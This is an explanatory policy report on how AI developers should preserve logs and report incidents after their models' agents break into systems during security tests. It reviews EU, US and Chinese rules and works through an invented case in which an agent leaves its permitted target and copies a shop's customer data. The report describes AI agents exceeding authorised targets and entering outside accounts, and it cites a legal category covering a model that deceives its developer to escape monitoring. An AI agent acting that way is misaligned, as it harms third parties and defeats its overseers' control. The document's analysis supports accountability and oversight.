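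OpenAI may also have had no settled rule about who should send such a notice. In its August report, it listed notifying affected parties among the decisions that a new response procedure would assign to particular people. The government received its notice 15 days after that report was published. A developer can settle this in advance by naming one person who must send the first notice within a set number of hours, and a deputy to send it if that person is away.

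For a health insurance portal, the contents of the transcript are also a concern, because people can't change their medical history the way they can change a leaked password. If any of the files contained personal records, OpenAI's logs may hold a copy, and the government would need to know who at OpenAI had been able to read it.

### Looking for older incidents

A developer that finds one incident should search its records for others. OpenAI did this after the Hugging Face attack, and by 28 July it had found a few accounts that its models had entered during other tests.

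Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three organisations during tests that went back to April. By then, the earliest breach was at least 91 days old. How a company finds such a breach shows which of its controls worked. If a victim complained, the reporting channel worked. If staff found the breach by searching old transcripts, the company had kept searchable records for long enough, but either its live monitoring had raised no alert or nobody had acted on one. A disclosure should therefore explain how the company discovered each breach, as OpenAI did when it described the alert of 19 July and the matching credentials.

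It should also describe the search. "We found three" means little unless readers know how many test runs the company examined, from which months, and what it looked for. A search for the names of outside services, for instance, could miss an agent that reached a server by its IP address. If the company records the search terms and the number of runs, somebody else can repeat the search later with better terms, provided the transcripts still exist.

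## What the law requires to be kept and reported

A company that finds an old incident in its records may have missed a legal deadline for reporting it. The European Union now sets such deadlines for both software makers and AI model developers, while California and New York set them only for AI model developers.

In the EU, reports about products go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and to ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, while reports about the most capable AI models go to the AI Office, part of the European Commission.

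| Rule | Who must act | Trigger | Deadline and recipient | Records to keep | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of hardware and software sold in the EU; partly, open-source foundations | Attackers exploit a flaw in the product, or a severe incident affects its security | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report; CSIRT and ENISA | Technical documents, at least 10 years (from December 2027) | 11 September 2026 |
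| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of the systems | Use of the system (logs); serious incident (reports) | 2 to 15 days; national authority | Logs, at least six months; documents, 10 years | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers of the models | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; AI Office | No fixed period | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
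| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developers that signed it | Serious incident involving the model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days; AI Office | Incident documents, 5 years; model documents, 10 years | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, Office of Emergency Services; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Unredacted versions of published documents, 5 years | 1 January 2026 |
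| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Safety incident | 72 hours; a state office | No rule on session logs | 1 January 2027 |
| US export rules | Exporters of controlled hacking tools | Sale or transfer abroad | Licence in advance, unless an exception applies; Commerce Department | Transaction records, 5 years | March 2022 for these tools |
| China's vulnerability rules | Providers of network products | Learning of a flaw in the product | 2 days; industry ministry | Log of reports received, six months | 1 September 2021 |

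None of these rules clearly requires a developer to log what a vetted customer does with a general-purpose model. The reporting duties depend on someone having the facts, but they mostly let the company decide whether to collect them.

### Exploited flaws in European products

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities in their products. They must also report severe incidents that affect a product's security, such as an intruder adding malicious code to its update channel.

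For an exploited vulnerability, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours, both counted from when it becomes aware. The notification describes the product, the general nature of the flaw and the exploit, and what users can do. A final report, due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, covers the severity, the fix and any information about the attacker. For a severe incident, the final report is due one month after the 72-hour notification. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

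According to the European Commission's summary of these rules, *Cyber Resilience Act*, the manufacturer reports only once, through a single online platform that ENISA runs. The CSIRT that receives the report passes it to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is sold.

The act counts a flaw as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it in a system without the owner's permission. The European Commission (2026) repeats this definition in a supplementary act. A recital, or explanatory note, accompanying the European Union's *Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024) adds that flaws found through good-faith testing should not require notification. If an AI developer's model finds a flaw in a test environment, the developer's report to the vendor therefore doesn't start the 24-hour deadline. It may do so if the developer has also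 seen someone use the flaw to attack a real system. The report should state whether the developer has seen such an attack and include the evidence.

The time limit for reporting starts when a manufacturer becomes "aware", which is partly a matter of judgement. *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu, explains the Commission's non-binding test, which is whether an initial assessment has reached a reasonable degree of certainty. When the reporting platform opened in September, it had no field for when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited flaw, so manufacturers need their own dated record of who made the assessment and when.

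According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a customer's complaint or a media report can start the reporting period, and the duty to report continues after the manufacturer stops supporting the product. But the act doesn't oblige companies to search their old products for past attacks.

The two volunteers behind the parcel add-on probably have no duty to report. The act covers software supplied in the course of a commercial activity and generally excludes open-source work that earns no money. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the duty extends to open-source stewards, organisations such as foundations that support a project, to the extent that they help develop the product. Two people with no organisation behind them aren't stewards. However, a company that sells a ready-made web shop containing the add-on is a manufacturer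 and must report if attackers exploit the add-on's flaw in its product. Small companies can't be fined under the act for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### The AI Act's logs arrive late

The logging rule in the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that the act classifies as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically. Under Article 19, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Authorities can demand access to the logs.

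Legislators have postponed these duties. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, gives the new dates. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI used as a safety component in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Even then, these requirements probably won't cover the four testers' agent. Security testing isn't among the listed uses, and a recital excludes components whose only purpose is cyber security from the software that counts as protecting critical infrastructure. Delays in discovering recent incidents support keeping logs for about 180 days, so the six-month minimum is still a useful precedent.

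Article 19 also covers only logs under the provider's control. If a customer keeps the text in its own cloud storage, the provider may have little to preserve or hand over. Deployers of high-risk systems have a separate six-month duty to keep the logs they control, so the record should still exist, but an authority would have to request it from the deployer instead of the provider.

### Serious incidents with general-purpose models

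Different duties apply to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the act's term for the most capable ones. Article 55 requires them to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the 2026 amendments didn't postpone it. The amendments gave the AI Office stronger powers, including the ability to impose payments of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for each day that a breach continues.

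The article sets no number of days. The European Commission's Code of Practice does, in its chapter on safety and security:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

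The period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. The initial report gives the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, and the developer's response. The developer can mark any information it doesn't have yet as missing. It then sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed.

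The Code is optional. As the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, developers may show in other ways that they comply with the act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The difference matters for hacking because the act defines a serious incident by its harm to people, fundamental rights, infrastructure, property or the environment, without listing cyber attacks. A developer that hasn't signed the Code could argue that a break-in doesn't count until one of those harms follows. A signatory has five days to report a serious break-in, although the Code doesn't define how bad a break-in must be to qualify.

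The Code also requires signatories to keep the documents they gather about an incident for at least five years, but this doesn't help if the original log is already gone. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, summarises the Commission's reasoning that early signs of an incident are scattered and easily overwritten, so companies should track them beforehand. According to the firm, the Commission also says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should encourage early reporting, though the firm doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

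### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first such law in the United States and the milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

Two summaries of the law disagree about who must report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the duty applies only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, while Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says it applies to all frontier developers. The official digest in the California Legislature's *SB 53* supports Brookings. It describes a reporting channel for any frontier developer and for members of the public, and a separate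 requirement that only large developers submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

SB 53's reporting trigger is much narrower than the EU's. A critical safety incident means, roughly, one of four things: stolen or altered weights that lead to death or injury, a catastrophe that the model helped cause, a loss of control that leads to death or injury, or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a much higher risk of catastrophe. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Most break-ins would not qualify. The attack on Hugging Face in July killed nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would have depended mainly on whether the agents' behaviour amounted to the fourth kind of incident.

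The law requires only that reports give the date and nature of the incident and whether it involved a frontier model. The state may share the reports with federal agencies, but they are exempt from public-records requests to protect trade secrets and details of flaws. Outsiders will therefore have to rely on the anonymised annual summaries that the state must publish from 2027.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its reporting deadline for large developers is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days, so a company covered by both laws would in practice follow New York's deadline. Illinois's SB 315 needs a separate check because California's definitions and deadlines don't carry over to other states.

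### One break-in, several clocks

Suppose the four testers use their vetted account in June 2027 to examine a client's test server. The server runs checkout software from a Dutch company. Their agent discovers an unknown flaw in the software, follows a stored link to the live server of a German shop that isn't a client, and uses the flaw there to read 10,000 customers' addresses. (All of this is invented.)

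- **1 June:** the agent breaks in.
- **3 June, 10:00:** the German shop discovers the break-in and tells the Dutch company.
- **4 June, 16:00:** the Dutch company establishes that an intruder used a flaw in its software.
- **8 June:** the shop's list of network addresses reaches the AI developer, which matches them with the testers' session.
- **18 June:** the Dutch company releases a fix.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, also requires the shop to report a breach of personal data within 72 hours.

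| Who reports | To whom | Latest date | Facts the report needs | Who has them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German shop | Data protection authority | 6 June, 10:00 | Whose data, and how many people | The shop, from its server logs |
| Dutch company | Dutch CSIRT and ENISA | Warning 5 June, 16:00; notification 7 June, 16:00; final report 2 July | The flaw, the exploit, the remedy, and any known attacker | The company knows the software; the agent's log shows how the exploit worked |
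| AI developer | AI Office | 13 June under the Code | The harm, the chain of events, and the model's part in them | The developer has the session; the shop knows the harm |
| Testing firm | AI developer | "Immediately", under its contract | The permitted target and the reason for the test | The testers |

California's and New York's clocks probably don't start, because nobody was hurt and the damage is far below a catastrophe.

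The Dutch company's first two reports are due before anybody knows that an AI agent was responsible. The company can still write the early warning, which needs little more than the fact of exploitation and the countries where the product is on sale. The agent's log, which shows every step of the exploit, would allow a much better final report, but neither the CRA nor the Code requires the AI developer to give it to the company. The developer must report to the AI Office and may also voluntarily notify a CSIRT, which must then inform the manufacturer. A developer could close this gap by promising, in its terms and incident procedure, to send the manufacturer the steps of the exploit on the day the developer finds them.

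It isn't certain that the CRA's clock should have started, because there may have been no malicious actor if the agent strayed on its own. The exemption for good-faith testing doesn't fit well, because the German shop never agreed to a test. On 4 June, however, the Dutch company sees only an intruder who copied addresses, so the reasonable reading is that the intruder was malicious. The company can correct the account in its final report. If it turns out to be wrong, the CRA protects it, because notifying doesn't in itself increase a company's liability.

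If only the testers hold the text of their sessions, the developer has an alert and some metadata on 8 June, but no transcript. It can still meet the five-day deadline because the Code accepts a report with gaps. The root-cause analysis is harder because it has to cover the inputs and outputs that led to the break-in, which the testers may refuse to share. A contract could address this in advance by requiring customers to hand over the relevant transcript whenever the developer has a legal duty to report.

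If the developer holds the logs and deletes them after 30 days, the entries for 1 June are gone on 1 July. The final report is due 60 days after the incident is resolved, or 17 August if the 18 June fix resolves it. The developer therefore has to stop deletion on 8 June, not when it starts writing the report.

### Export control

Before AI models could write exploits, governments had already made records a condition of supplying hacking tools. Through the Wassenaar Arrangement, 42 countries coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods. Each country puts the agreed list into its own law because the arrangement has no legal force. In December 2013 the members added tools connected with "intrusion software" to the list, after reports that companies had sold surveillance systems to repressive governments.

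Under the definition, intrusion software avoids detection by monitoring tools or defeats a device's protections, and it also either extracts or changes data or alters a program's normal path so that outside instructions can run. Most working exploits meet this definition. The members controlled the systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology (in export law, the know-how) for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

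Security researchers objected that the controlled know-how included ordinary vulnerability reports. When the US government proposed its version in 2015, Google warned that it might need thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of licences to discuss flaws with its own staff and others abroad. The members amended the list in December 2017. The controls on technology no longer apply to exchanging information needed to respond to a cyber incident, or to vulnerability disclosure, which means identifying a flaw, reporting it to those responsible for fixing it, or working with them on the repair.

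Under these rules, the testers could send the Dutch company a full account of the flaw, including how to exploit it, without a licence. The exemption covers technology but not tools, so it wouldn't apply if they sold a platform that generates and controls exploits. The US rules, in force since March 2022, allow many such sales under a licence exception, but not if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will attack systems without their owners' permission.

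The exporter must keep its records for five years after the latest event in the transaction, such as the export itself or a known resale. The records include contracts, correspondence, notes and payment records, and the Commerce Department can demand them. They show who bought a tool and what the seller knew about the buyer, much as an application form for vetted access does, but not what the buyer did with the tool. A developer that hosts its model can also record what users do with it, so a licence-style rule for AI could require more than export control does. Under such a rule, the developer could keep the application file for the same five years and the session text for a much shorter time.

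The existing rules apply less clearly to hosted models. The Commerce Department has long held that letting a customer use software remotely isn't in itself an export of that software. An exploit or a set of instructions that the model sends to a customer abroad may still be an export, and a customer can hardly claim the disclosure exemption for a flaw it doesn't intend to report. In June the government used its export powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to two models. The order shows how far those powers reach, but it sets no general rule for individual answers.

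The argument against extending these controls is that the 2013 list burdened the people who followed it, since defenders may wait weeks for a licence that criminals don't apply for. The argument for extending them is strongest for record-keeping, which delays nobody and gives investigators a starting point.

### When a government hears of the flaw first

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) relies on few people knowing about a flaw until there is a fix. Laws that require early reporting of flaws to governments enlarge that group, and some governments use flaws to break into other people's systems.

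China's rules go furthest. Since September 2021, providers of network products have had to report any vulnerability in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning of it, whether or not anyone has exploited it. The rules also forbid people to publish a flaw before it is fixed unless they consult the provider and the authorities, and to give undisclosed details to foreign organisations other than the provider. A researcher in China could therefore report an undisclosed flaw to a foreign vendor but not to a foreign coordinator.

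A developer outside China can't avoid this effect by reporting only to the vendor. If it gives a vendor that sells in China 30 days' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor obeys the rule, the ministry may have the details up to 28 days before the public does. Anthropic had reported more than 5,000 flaws by November, so the number that reach the ministry this way could be large.

Such a rule can help defenders, because a ministry that knows of a flaw can warn power stations and hospitals and press a slow vendor to fix it. But the ministry may also pass the flaw to spies. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, reported that organisations linked to China's Ministry of State Security could get the reports. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks from China. The timing fits, but the rise could have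 many other causes, and neither finding shows that a particular report led to a particular attack.

The ministry can also press companies to report more than the rules require. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company told the Apache Software Foundation about Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program. The ministry then suspended its partnership with the company for six months because the company hadn't told it promptly. The rules require vendors to report flaws but only encourage finders to do so.

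The EU also collects reports of flaws early, but only flaws that attackers already use, so keeping them secret protects users much less. The CSIRT that receives a report may delay passing it on, including when the flaw is going through coordinated disclosure. The remaining danger is that the reports could be stolen, and cyberresilienceact.eu's *A Newly Adopted Delegated Act Lets Authorities Hit Pause on Vulnerability Disclosure* calls the collection of unfixed, exploited flaws an extraordinary target. To limit that risk, the Cyber Resilience Act requires ENISA to share details of unfixed flaws only with people who need them, and the first notices don't have to contain a working exploit.

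The United States has no general law requiring people to report software flaws to the government. It has an internal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for flaws that its own agencies find or acquire. Under the version published in November 2017, agencies submit flaws that are new and not publicly known to a secretariat run by the NSA. Other agencies have five business days to state an interest. Representatives then weigh the danger to users against the value for intelligence, law enforcement and military operations, and consider the effects on companies and allies. If they decide to disclose a flaw, the government aims to tell the vendor within seven business days. If they decide to keep it secret, they review the decision every year. Agreements with foreign partners can exempt some flaws from the process.

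Supporters of letting agencies keep some flaws secret argue that an agency that disclosed every flaw would lose sources it needs to detect attacks, and that nobody else may ever find a given flaw. The best-known counterexample is EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows that the NSA reportedly used for years. The NSA warned Microsoft only after losing control of the exploit. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals.

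The argument for keeping flaws depends on the rate of rediscovery. At RAND's 2017 estimate of 5.7 percent a year, a yearly review looks sensible. If AI models raised the chance to 0.5 percent a day, the probability that someone else finds the flaw before its first review would be:

1 − 0.995³⁶⁵ ≈ 0.84

Nobody has measured today's rate, but a review every month or two would take little effort as a precaution. The process also affects AI developers that let the government test models before release. If the NSA finds a flaw during such a test, the flaw would presumably enter the process, and the agency might keep it secret. A developer can reduce this risk by searching for flaws first and reporting them to vendors no later than it tells the government.

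### Law, contract and promise

| Status | Examples | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | CRA and GDPR reports; Article 55 of the AI Act; SB 53; export records; from 2027, the RAISE Act and the first high-risk logging duties | Regulators and courts |
| Government policy | The US process for keeping or disclosing flaws | The president, within the executive branch |
| Contract | A vetted user's duty to report misuse; limits on targets; Anthropic's 30-day retention | The other party to the contract |
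| Voluntary | The Code of Practice; finders' disclosure deadlines; NIST's incident practices; early government access to new models; the White House accord | Nobody directly |

The newest voluntary measure is the accord that President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes a scheme of internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditors could help with record-keeping by checking, before an incident, whether a company's logs are complete. But the accord isn't legally enforceable, so a company could dismiss its auditor without breaking the law.

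Other laws can make a company's promises binding. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, for example by promising to delete text and then keeping it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a developer's framework said it keeps the logs of vetted cyber users for 180 days, California could penalise it for deleting them after 30. This gives developers a reason to leave specific numbers out of their frameworks, so legislators who want the logs kept would do better to set the period themselves.
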